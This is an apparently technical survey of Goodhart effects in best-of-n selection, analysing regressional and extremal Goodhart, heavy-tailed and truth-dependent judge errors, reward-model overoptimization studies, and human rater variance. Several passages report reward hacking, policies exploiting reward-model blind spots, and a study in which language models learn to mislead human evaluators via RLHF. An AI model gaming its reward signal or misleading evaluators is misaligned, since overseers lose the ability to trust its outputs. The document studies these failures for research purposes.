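*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds. In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the relationship, and in adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals does. The other two, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only selection, which is all that best-of-n does.

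*Regressional Goodhart* means that selecting for a high measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's model is

M = G + normal(μ, σ²),

where M is the measure and G the goal. A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a large positive error, so G is lower than M suggests. They call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect and say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

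*Extremal Goodhart* means that cases with extreme values of the measure may differ from the ordinary cases where people observed how the measure relates to the goal. It takes two forms. In *model insufficiency*, someone fits a simple relationship that is roughly right in the ordinary range and wrong outside it. In a *change in regime*, the relationship changes beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. For example, G might equal M + x up to a threshold and M + y above it.

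*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. If a coach picks basketball players by height alone, regressional Goodhart makes the team somewhat worse than the trend between height and ability predicts. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it may not show up under weak selection.

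### Five kinds of judge

To apply these definitions, let the goal be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and rescale the approval scores so that false answers average 0 and true ones average 1. The scores of any judge with a positive true-answer edge then fit the form "score = truth + error", where the error averages zero in each group. Judges differ in how their errors vary.

If the errors follow the same bell curve for true and false answers, this is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model with a goal that takes only two values. In the earlier case, one answer in ten is true, and true answers score one point, or one standard deviation, higher on average. With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages about 2.8 and the winner is true 53 percent of the time, so error contributes about 2.3 points. With 10,000 candidates, the score averages about 4.3 and the winner is true 83 percent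 of the time, so error contributes about 3.5 points. Adding candidates therefore makes the score overstate the winner by more, even though the winner is more likely to be true.

When false answers are in a large majority, the effect is the same but more of the winners are false. In the earlier case with an edge of 0.2 spreads, 78 percent of winners were false even with a million candidates. Selection still helped, because a random pick would be false 90 percent of the time. A false winner is therefore not enough to diagnose an extremal effect.

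Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of truth also fit the verbal definition of regressional Goodhart, although they aren't normally distributed. With such errors, the true share returns to the base rate, as the tail-shape results showed. If errors vary more for false answers, the average error is still zero in each group, but the typical size of an error depends on whether the answer is true.

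The judge from the earlier three-band example, which fails only in the top 1 percent, is a clear case of a change in regime.

| Errors in the approval score | True share at the top as n grows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Same bell curve for true and false answers | Rises towards 1 | Regressional |
| Same bell curve, false answers in a large majority | Rises towards 1, but may stay low at any practical n | Regressional |
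| Same exponential tail | Levels off above the base rate | Regressional |
| Same power-law tail | Rises, then falls back to the base rate | Disputed |
| Bell curves, wider for false answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 | Disputed |
| Judge fails on unusual, high-scoring answers | Rises, then falls to the true share among those answers | Extremal |

### What the Gaussian proof rules out

The dispute over the labels began with an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. When they selected answers by a smaller model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell as selection grew stronger.

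They asked whether regressional Goodhart alone could produce this fall. Let X be the gold score, Z an independent error, and X + Z the score used for selection. If X and Z are both normal, then

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The gold score X and the selected score X + Z are jointly normal, so the best prediction of X from X + Z is linear, and its slope is their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of X + Z. If the gold score and the error Z have equal variance, then on average half of any excess in the selected score comes from the gold score. Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for a normal gold score and small, bounded errors with any distribution.

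Since the slope is positive, the expected gold score must rise with the selected score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall in gold score, because selection moves answers away from those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops improving them.

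But the proof doesn't establish that the cause is extremal, because the noise may violate its assumptions. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) analyzes such noise by taking a true value V and an independent error X, and keeping only cases where V + X exceeds a threshold t. If X is *subexponential* (roughly, heavier-tailed than any exponential), and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor, the expected V among these cases returns to its ordinary average as t grows. When the sum of two independent draws from a subexponential distribution is extremely large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.

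They also prove a converse. Selection raises an unbounded V without limit if the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, tends to zero as t grows. Normal errors satisfy this condition.

For true and false answers, the two theorems correspond to limits already derived from the tail odds. The true share rises towards 1 when errors are bell-shaped and returns to the base rate when they are subexponential.

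These theorems concern all answers above a threshold, whereas best-of-n returns a single winner. Given the runner-up's score, however, the winner is a random draw from all the higher-scoring answers the writer could have produced. The runner-up's score is therefore a threshold that rises with n, so the same limits apply.

Thomas and Kwa call the heavy-tailed case regressional because the error is independent of the goal. Gao and colleagues treat a fall in the gold score as a sign of an effect that their regressional model doesn't cover. The two sets of mathematical results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the noise, and the disagreement is over how broadly to use the word "regressional".

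"Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain from selection disappears. If errors are independent, selection can't do worse than that, so the top-scored answer is never less likely to be true than a random pick. This is because, for any fixed error x, selection keeps only cases where V is at least t − x, which can't lower the average V. Since this holds for every x, it also holds on average.

If the share of true answers among the most-approved answers falls below the base rate, the judge's errors must depend on whether the answer is true. A fall that stays above the base rate doesn't show this, because independent heavy-tailed errors can also cause it.

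Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for best-of-n would eventually fail this test. It has the form d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved from the original answers. The curve drops below its starting value once d exceeds α/β. Independent errors could not produce that drop, but a fitted curve is weaker evidence than a measured one.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also favour dependence as the explanation for the fall. They tested two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed too, independence would have prevented the fall, so they suggest that answers with large errors tend to have features that lower their true value. They acknowledge that the reward models in the original experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors.

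### Why a wider false spread fits neither label

A wider spread of scores among false answers looks regressional for two reasons. First, the writer and the judge stay the same as n grows, so the score distributions for true and false answers don't change. Second, best-of-n can't introduce new kinds of answer. It raises any answer's chance of being returned by at most a factor of n, so a persuasive mistake that appears once in 10,000 draws is returned from at most 1 percent of batches of 100.

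On the other hand, the relationship between score and truth does reverse at the top. In the worked case with δ = 0.5, σ_T = 1 and σ_F = 1.25, and equal numbers of true and false answers, the logarithm of the tail odds at score s is

0.098 + 0.5s − 0.18s².

The squared term has little effect at middling scores. At s = 0.5, dropping it changes the estimated share of true answers only from 58 to 59 percent. At s = 4, dropping it raises the estimate from 31 to 89 percent. Someone who checked the judge mainly on ordinary answers could easily settle on the straight-line formula and trust the highest scores far too much.

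This closely matches Manheim and Garrabrant's description of model insufficiency. In one of their examples, people treat a relationship as a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, but selection then moves into the range where those terms matter.

The classification depends on which relationship is meant. The distribution of scores given whether a candidate is true stays the same throughout, but the probability that a candidate is true given its score rises and then falls as the score increases. Manheim and Garrabrant don't specify in their definitions which relationship to use, and they note that the two effects often occur together.

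### Defining the effects by cause or by reversal

One could define the two effects by cause, with regressional Goodhart coming from independent noise and extremal Goodhart from a relationship that changes or is modelled badly. Heavy-tailed independent errors would then be regressional, even when adding candidates does harm. A wider spread among false candidates would still be a mixed case, because the noise is larger for false candidates than for true ones.

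Alternatively, one could call an effect extremal whenever a higher score stops being better evidence of truth. Heavy-tailed errors and a wider spread of scores among false answers both become extremal under this definition. The definition is easier to apply, since a researcher can rank answers of known truth by score and check whether the share of true ones falls toward the top. But best-of-n depends on the judge only through the share of true answers at each rank, as Gui and colleagues showed, so a researcher can't tell from its results why the judge makes mistakes.

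The definition by cause is more useful for choosing a remedy than the definition by reversal, which predicts only that adding candidates will eventually hurt. If the problem is independent noise, more precise judgments help, but more examples of how scores usually relate to truth don't, because they don't reduce the noise in the next score. If the problem is extremal, training data from the region where the judge fails would help. A random sample provides little of this data, since only about 100 of every 10,000 answers are in the top 1 percent.

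Gao and colleagues' findings are consistent with this division but don't prove it. They interpret β, which controls the downturn, as mainly extremal, and link α, which controls the initial gain, to regressional Goodhart. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Training on more comparisons also improved gold scores and reduced deterioration, but the pattern in the two coefficients was less clear.

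They also calculate the effect of collecting fresh human judgments and retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning. The final gold score would rise by β·d·log k, where β comes from their formula for reinforcement learning, and the α term would not change. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and it assumes that both coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

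A more precise judge doesn't always remove the downturn. In the worked case, halving both spreads has the same effect as doubling the edge. Either change delays the crossover, but the limit is still zero because false answers remain 1.25 times as spread out as true ones. The limit changes only if the two spreads become equal or true answers become more spread out than false ones.

When errors are heavy-tailed, it matters how the judges' scores are combined. Suppose three judges score each answer with independent errors of tail index 3. The average score's error still has a tail index of 3, since one huge error is enough to produce a huge average. The median is far too high only if at least two judges' scores are far too high, which doubles the index to 6. With the median, the gain from selection still eventually disappears, but after the peak it shrinks like n^(−1/6) instead of n^(−1/3).

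Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning. But compressing the scores afterwards does not change which answer best-of-n selects, because the ranking stays the same.

Another remedy, which Demski and Garrabrant recommend for regressional Goodhart, is to use Bayes' rule to replace the raw measure with the expected value of the goal given that measure. This removes the predictable disappointment but may not improve the choice. With equal spreads, the probability of truth always rises with the score, so the corrected and raw scores pick the same winner.

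The correction does improve the choice when the relationship isn't monotonic. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, the goal y follows a standard normal distribution, and the measure is y + 10 or y − 10 with equal probability. With 100 candidates, choosing the highest measure effectively gives the best of the 50 or so that received +10, whose y averages about 2.25. The Bayes estimate recovers y almost exactly, so choosing by it gives the best of all 100, whose y averages 2.51.

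In the worked case with a wider false spread, by Bayes' rule, the candidate most likely to be true is the one whose score is closest to 1.39, where the tail odds peak. As n grows, the chance that this candidate is true approaches 61 percent, while the chance that the top-scored answer is true goes to zero. For the Student judge with one true answer in ten, the same method gives a limit of about 23 percent instead of 10 percent.

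These gains require knowing the score distributions well. Demski and Garrabrant warn that Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute and can be trusted only if the assumed model can represent reality. They are more concerned about extremal Goodhart, where selection favours the answers that model rates highly.

### When errors depend on truth

Independence is a strong assumption that rules out the wider false spread Yano and colleagues often measured. There is also reason to expect dependence, since only false answers can cause a judge to fall for a persuasive mistake. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice, and they report that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make their theorem false.

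Their counterexample resembles a wider false spread. The true value V follows a standard bell curve. The error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every V. If the error had the same variance at every V, selection would raise V without limit. Here selection doesn't, because almost all very high scores come from cases where V lies between −1 and 1.

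Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected V as 0, but it is 1. Among the cases with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold, so they make up nearly all the cases that pass when the threshold is high. Kwa and colleagues' point still holds because V stays bounded.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also make selection far worse than a random choice. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail when the goal is very low. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls without limit. Equal variances therefore don't make selection safe if the tails differ. The same mechanism can reduce the share of true answers among those selected to zero.

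El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender whose measure underestimates how addictive the content is for the user. They used best-of-n selection, drawing 100,000 versions of the recommender at random and picking the one with the highest measure. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, but the selected version scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among all versions was 56,539. They present this simplified example as suggestive, not as evidence that such failures happen in practice.

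El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the error is independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimization is useless and strong if it is harmful. They judge this by the correlation between measure and goal among the top cases. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, the expected goal levels off at about 0.90 as the measure increases. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to its original average.

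Selection can still work when the correlation vanishes. With normal errors, the correlation among top cases tends to zero while the goal keeps rising. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore add a "benign" category for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, and reserve "strong" for cases where the goal approaches its minimum. By these definitions, bell curves with equal spread are benign, power-law errors independent of truth are weak, and a wider spread among false candidates is strong.

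Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is greater than b, the expected goal above a high threshold t grows like

t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The goal therefore still rises, and they conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That is true of their example but not in general, because in a jointly normal pair the error's mean can change with the goal while its spread stays fixed. When the spread is wider among false candidates, the tails are still light, but dependence changes the outcome completely. Even for jointly normal pairs, the condition on the variances matters. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the formula gives −t/6, so a higher score means a lower expected goal.

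In their other case, the goal G follows an exponential distribution and low values of G make large errors more likely. As the threshold t rises, the expected goal falls to zero like (η/t)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now describes the error's tail, which is lighter when b is larger. At a threshold ten times the smallest error, the expected goal is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail reduces the expected goal more because, under this form of dependence, it makes a large error stronger evidence of a low goal. So when errors depend on the goal, we can't predict the harm from tail weight alone.

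Dependence and heavy tails also limit a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original answers, measuring the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, loosening this penalty can raise the true value without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true value. It needs to move only about c/t of its probability onto answers scoring above t. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

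Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on the number of candidates, n. With 10,000 candidates, it is about 8.2 for both judges in the earlier worked comparison. Yet the winner is true 99.7 percent of the time when true answers have the wider spread, and 19 percent of the time when false answers do.

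## Do automated approval scores show false answers winning at the top?

Only measurement can show whether real judges' scores vary more for false answers than for true ones, and whether false answers then win. Two large-scale preprints from October 2026 seem to disagree. Yano and colleagues found that false answers' scores usually do vary more, which would eventually put a false answer on top as candidates were added if the scores followed bell curves. Gui and colleagues found that extra candidates rarely did harm. Neither preprint records acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue.

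### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems come from MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). Six reward models scored every answer: four from the Skywork family, RAMO, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (RB2). All six rank near the top of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. To estimate accuracy at a given n, Yano and colleagues drew n answers from the pool, kept the top-scored one, and repeated this 1,000 times.

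The means and variances of the scores cover three sets of answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the same model on MATH, and Pythia-12B, an older and weaker model, on MATH. Six judges scored each set, giving 18 comparisons. True answers had the higher mean in all 18, and false answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve one judge, Skywork's Qwen3-4B model, on MATH.

The difference in variance between true and false answers is much larger in some cases than in others. On GSM8K, RB2's scores had a variance of 0.37 among true answers and 1.3 among false ones, so the standard deviation was 1.87 times as large for false answers. On Pythia-12B's answers, four of the six judges' scores were only about 3 to 7 percent more spread out for false answers than for true ones.

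Yano and colleagues also counted how often each combination of mean and spread occurred in individual problem instances. The mean for false answers was at least as high as the mean for true ones in 11.11 percent of instances. Subtracting their published figures from each other gives the frequency of all four combinations.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Share of problem instances |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 70.8% |
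| True | True, or equal | 18.1% |
| False, or equal | False, or equal | 9.7% |
| False, or equal | True | 1.4% |

If all these scores followed bell curves, the share of true answers among the highest-scoring ones would tend to zero in about 80 percent of instances. When false answers had a higher mean score than true ones, the gap was usually small. False answers averaged at least one point higher on the judge's scale in 3.5 percent of instances, and at least two points higher in 1.4 percent.

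### Problems that the average hides

Average accuracy did not collapse. For four of the judges, Yano and colleagues report accuracy both over all problems and over the problems where they found that adding candidates eventually did harm.

| Judge | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Harmed problems, n = 32 | Harmed problems, highest | Harmed problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
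| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% at 256 | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% at 512 | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% at 256 | 4.9% |
| RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 19.0% at 32 | 5.7% |

With every judge, overall accuracy rises by three to six percentage points while accuracy on the harmed problems falls, in three cases to less than a third of its earlier value. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that 8,192 candidates are better than 32 and miss that, on some problems, the larger batch nearly always returns a false answer.

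The size of the fall on the harmed problems calls for some caution because Yano and colleagues chose these problems by their results. A draw of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 includes the pool's top-scored answer more than half the time, with or without repeats, so accuracy at that size depends heavily on whether each problem's top-scored answer is true. Some problems will look harmed because a false answer happened to score highest in that pool, and a fresh pool of 10,000 might show a smaller fall.

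A reversed edge, where false answers tend to score higher than true ones, is especially easy to miss in an average. Suppose that half the candidate answers to each of 100 questions are true, and that true and false answers have equally spread scores. On 89 questions the average score of true answers is one standard deviation higher, and on the other 11 the average score of false answers is one standard deviation higher. With ten candidates per question, the top-scored answer is true 86 percent of the time on the 89 questions and 14 percent on the 11. With 100 candidates, it is true 94 and 6 percent of the time. Averaged over all questions, the rate rises from 50 percent with one candidate to 78 percent with ten and 84 percent with 100, even though adding candidates lowers it on the 11 questions.

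Reversals and weak edges are probably more common on hard questions. According to Rakhsha and colleagues, a language model produces fewer correct answers to harder questions, and the reward model is less likely to distinguish them from incorrect ones. A benchmark average combines these questions with easy ones, where selection can do little to raise or lower accuracy.

### Thirty-two answers per question

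Gui and colleagues used smaller pools and a wider range of tasks. They took 32 answers per question from four language models (Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o-mini) from PPE, a public benchmark. The five tasks were MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), IFEval (following instructions, with compliance checked by a program) and MBPP+ (short Python programs). Each task had just over 500 questions. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

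For each question, the analysis subtracted the share of true answers among all 32 from the share among the four that the judge scored highest. A negative average means that the top four were true less often than the full set. The average was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+.

| Judge on MBPP+ | True answer wins a pair | Excess of true answers in the top four | Best number of candidates | Loss of accuracy from there to 32 |
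|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |

The pairwise column predicts how soon best-of-n starts to hurt. Two judges prefer the true program in more than half of pairs, and for them a second candidate helps. The other four prefer the false program slightly or clearly more often, so best-of-n is worse than a single answer even with two candidates. These four are therefore poor examples of a judge that looks good on average and fails only at the top, since they also fail on ordinary pairs and a simple test of pairwise accuracy would have shown this. Eurus-RM-7B comes closest to the rise and fall that the theory describes, and it is the only one of the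 65 combinations that met Gui and colleagues' statistical standard for that pattern. Its loss is 5.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 10.0.

An interval that wide also means that a loss of two or three points could easily go undetected in the other 59 combinations, since each task has about 500 questions. The count of six also depends somewhat on the cut-off. With the top two answers instead of the top four, one combination on GPQA also turned negative, and with the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B became very slightly positive.

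The MBPP+ averages also hide variation between the models that wrote the programs. On programs by Llama-3-8B, the share of correct programs in Eurus-RM-7B's top four was 13.0 points higher than in its ordinary selection, while on programs by Claude 3 Haiku it was 12.7 points lower. The loss by 32 candidates was 1.1 points on Llama-3-8B's programs and 17.8 on Claude 3 Haiku's. The other five judges also did well on some models' programs and badly on others', so a low figure for a judge depends partly on which models' programs it scored.

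In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems (the MATH-500 subset) and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question visible and once with the answer alone. With the question visible, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported fall in accuracy as the number of candidates grew. The only such fall with the answer alone was for the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500, where accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256.

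The unusual input format seems to have contributed at least as much to the judge's failure as the missing question did. In the failing condition, Gui and colleagues left out the question and submitted the answer as if the user had written it. When they instead replaced each question with "[Question omitted]" and kept the usual format, in which a user asks and an assistant answers, the peak moved to 96 candidates and the loss shrank to an unsupported 0.8 points. The failure may therefore have little bearing on how people normally use this judge.

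### Why wider spreads did little visible harm

Both preprints use Skywork's Qwen3-4B model as a judge, and their results for it agree fairly well. On MATH, Yano and colleagues found that its scores were more spread out for true answers than for false ones, and Gui and colleagues found that its accuracy on MATH-500 was still highest at 256 candidates. On GSM8K, Yano and colleagues found that scores were more spread out for false answers, and Gui and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 24 candidates and was 0.3 points lower at 256, a drop that could be due to chance. This is only a rough check because different language models wrote the answers.

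Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the number of candidates. The PPE pools stop at 32. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as harmed, three of the four judges did better at 256 or 512 candidates than at 32, and a study limited to 32 would have recorded no fall. Iyengar proves a related bound for judges that only pass or fail an answer. The bound compares such a judge with one that passes just as many true answers but no false ones. The loss of accuracy is at most the number of candidates times the average rate at which false answers pass. If one false answer in 1,000 passes, the loss with 32 candidates is at most 3.2 percentage points. With 8,192 candidates, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so doesn't limit the loss.

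The edge also matters. The next table applies the earlier median calculation for bell curves to the rounded means and variances from Yano and colleagues, assuming for simplicity that half the answers are true.

| Answers and judge | False spread divided by true spread | Edge divided by difference in spreads | Best scores level at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, RAMO | 1.47 | 1.7 | 30 candidates |
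| GSM8K, RB2 | 1.87 | 2.4 | 170 |
| MATH, Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 1.48 | 2.9 | 800 |
| GSM8K, Skywork Qwen3-8B | 1.85 | 3.1 | 1,500 |
| GSM8K, Skywork Llama-8B | 1.13 | 8.8 | over 100 billion |

All five rows use answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and belong to the "wider false spread" pattern. RAMO and Skywork Qwen3-1.7B have almost the same ratio of spreads on MATH, but RAMO's edge is 0.8 true spreads and the Skywork model's is 1.4, so the Skywork model requires more than 25 times as many candidates. Yano and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred particularly often with RAMO, as one would expect from the first row. No one would ever see the reversal predicted for the Skywork model in the last row.

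These numbers are too uncertain to use as forecasts. Yano and colleagues don't specify whether their variances describe answers to one question at a time or answers pooled over many questions, and pooling would inflate both variances. The calculation also assumes that the bell curve holds far above the mean, which may be wrong.

Direct evidence indicates that the bell curve fits false answers' scores badly. For Pythia-12B's false answers to MATH, it passed a goodness-of-fit test on 45 percent of problems with the best-fitting Skywork judge and 9 percent with the worst. The published likelihoods imply that the fits used about 300 false answers per problem, too few to test the part of the tail that the winner would come from in a batch of several thousand.

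Variance can mislead here, because very low scores increase it but never win. On GSM8K, the scores of false answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail with all six judges.

Fitting a bell curve to each group's scores can badly mispredict how often the winner is true, as an invented example shows. Suppose true answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and spread 1. Nine in ten false answers follow one with mean 0 and spread 1, and the rest are obvious failures that score around −5, so the false answers overall have mean −0.5 and spread 1.8. With 50 answers of each kind, the winner is true about 80 percent of the time, and that share keeps rising as more candidates are added. The fitted curves would predict only 19 percent, because the obvious failures widen the false answers' spread without adding anything to the upper tail.

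Comparing variances can also understate the danger, as it would for Pythia-12B's answers. Most judges gave true and false answers nearly equal spreads of scores there, but four of the six gave false answers a longer upper tail than lower tail. The finding that false answers are "often wider" therefore accurately describes the measured variances but is weak evidence about which answers score highest. The finding that extra candidates are "rarely harmful" holds for averages over a few hundred questions with up to 32 candidates, but it is weak evidence about larger batches or single questions.

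### Which problems supply the failures

Code generation stands out. Gui and colleagues found that the false programs at the top of the MBPP+ rankings were more polished than other false programs. They were about 13 percent longer and more likely to parse without error in Python, define the requested function and include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or test assertions. These are associations, and Gui and colleagues don't claim that the polish caused the high scores. But a program can look competent and still fail on one unusual input, which is hard to notice without running the code.

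Running the program helps only if the tests are thorough. Stroebl et al. (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems whose tests miss many errors. Here a test suite takes the place of the approval score. Weaker models, which were right less often on a single attempt, also produced more false programs that passed. When Stroebl et al. penalized each false program accepted, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. This doesn't mean that accuracy itself peaks below ten.

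Hard questions are the other main source, whatever the subject. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) groups mathematics problems by how many attempts a language model needed before a checker accepted one. The share of accepted solutions that were false rose from the problems that needed two attempts to those that needed five to eight. Bayes' rule explains why the share rose. If a checker passes every true solution and 2 percent of false ones, about 2 percent of accepted solutions are false when half of all attempts are true, and about 28 percent are false when only one attempt in 20 is true.

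*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) goes further and argues that on hard questions, the chance of accepting a bad answer increases with the number of candidates. The argument holds the number of good candidates fixed while bad ones accumulate. This is a fair approximation as long as a batch is unlikely to contain any good answers, but in larger batches good answers accumulate too.

Separating hard questions from easy ones requires counting the true candidates for each question. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) sorts geometry problems into those with no correct candidate, one, two, and three or more. For each problem with both correct and incorrect candidates, it checks whether the best-scored correct one beats the best-scored incorrect one. The success rate needs to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of correct candidates. A judge that ranked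 32 candidates at random would put a correct one first 3 percent of the time if only one were correct, but half the time if 16 were. A 20 percent success rate would therefore be better than chance in the first case and worse than chance in the second.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that even on the elementary mathematics problems in GSM8K, average accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates in ordinary best-of-n grows. Gui and colleagues found no supported fall on the same problems using different judges and answers, so results from one judge aren't enough to declare a task safe.

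*Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) follows five randomly chosen questions as the number of candidates increases. On some of them, the top-scored answer was correct until the language model produced an incorrect answer that the reward model scored even higher. Five questions can't establish how common this is. The paper also links lower accuracy to a higher sampling temperature, which makes a language model's answers more varied. At higher temperatures, more of the incorrect answers were rare, and the reward model had more trouble telling rare incorrect answers from correct ones. The failure rate therefore depends partly on how the candidates were generated, even when the questions and the reward model stay the same.

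## Do human judges give false answers a wider spread of approval?

The wide spread of reward-model scores among false answers could come from the human judgments the models imitate or from the models' own errors. The closest experiments with human judges measured how often people approve false answers and what happens when a developer selects for approval. They did not measure whether approval varies more among many false answers to one question than among many true ones. Human scores also vary both because answers differ and because raters disagree, and having more people rate each answer reduces only the variation due to raters.

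### Differences between answers and disagreement between raters

Suppose that every possible rater scored a given answer. The average of those scores is the answer's persuasiveness, and the individual scores scatter around it because raters disagree. By the law of total variance, the variance of single ratings in a group of answers is the variance of persuasiveness from answer to answer, τ², plus the average variance among raters of the same answer, ω². If r independently chosen raters score each answer and the judge uses their average, then

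σ² = τ² + ω²/r.

In the running example, true answers average 60 with a spread of 10, and false ones average 50 with a spread of 20. Suppose these are single ratings, and the true answers' variance of 100 consists of 64 from differences in persuasiveness and 36 from disagreement among raters. The false answers' variance of 400 might be larger because raters disagree more about them (64 from persuasiveness, 336 from disagreement) or because they differ more in how persuasive they are (364 from persuasiveness, 36 from disagreement). The table shows how often the top-scored answer is true with 50 answers of each kind, calculated by numerical integration assuming bell curves.

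| Raters per answer | True spread | False spread, if raters disagree | True share at the top | False spread, if persuasiveness varies | True share at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 62% | 19.3 | 6% |
| 16 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 91% | 19.1 | 5% |
| Very many | 8 | 8 | 97% | 19.1 | 4% |

With one rater per answer, extra spread in the false answers' scores looks the same whether it comes from disagreement among raters or from persuasiveness. If it comes from disagreement, using four raters moves the crossover from about eight candidates to roughly 500, and using 16 moves it beyond any practical number. If it comes from persuasiveness, adding raters makes the result slightly worse, because averaging narrows the spread of the true answers' scores by a fifth and that of the false answers' scores by only a twentieth. True answers therefore lose more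 of their lucky high scores than false ones do.

A misconception that all raters share counts as persuasiveness, because it raises an answer's average approval across all possible raters. Adding more raters from the same population doesn't remove this effect.

Published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of their judgment raters share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had computer science and engineering students judge whether programs written by a language model were correct. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63, but a rater's verdict correlated with the program's actual correctness at only 0.49. Correctness explains about 24 percent (0.49²) of the variance in a rater's verdicts. If raters are interchangeable, another 39 percent is shared among them but unrelated to correctness, and 37 percent is disagreement. Averaging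 the verdicts of an unlimited number of such raters would raise the correlation with correctness only to 0.49/√0.63, or 0.62. The shared 39 percent probably includes reactions to the programming problem as well as to the program, so it overstates how much raters agree when comparing programs for the same problem.

Language models used as judges share errors too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), most of the other judges also rejected 61 to 88 percent of the right answers that a given judge wrongly rejected.

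### Answers with few ratings

Unequal numbers of ratings can create an apparent difference in spread where none exists, because averages of fewer ratings vary more. In school league tables, this is known as the small-schools phenomenon. Evans and colleagues note that the standard deviation of a school's average is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of pupils. The same effect can make small communities seem to have unusually high rates of kidney cancer.

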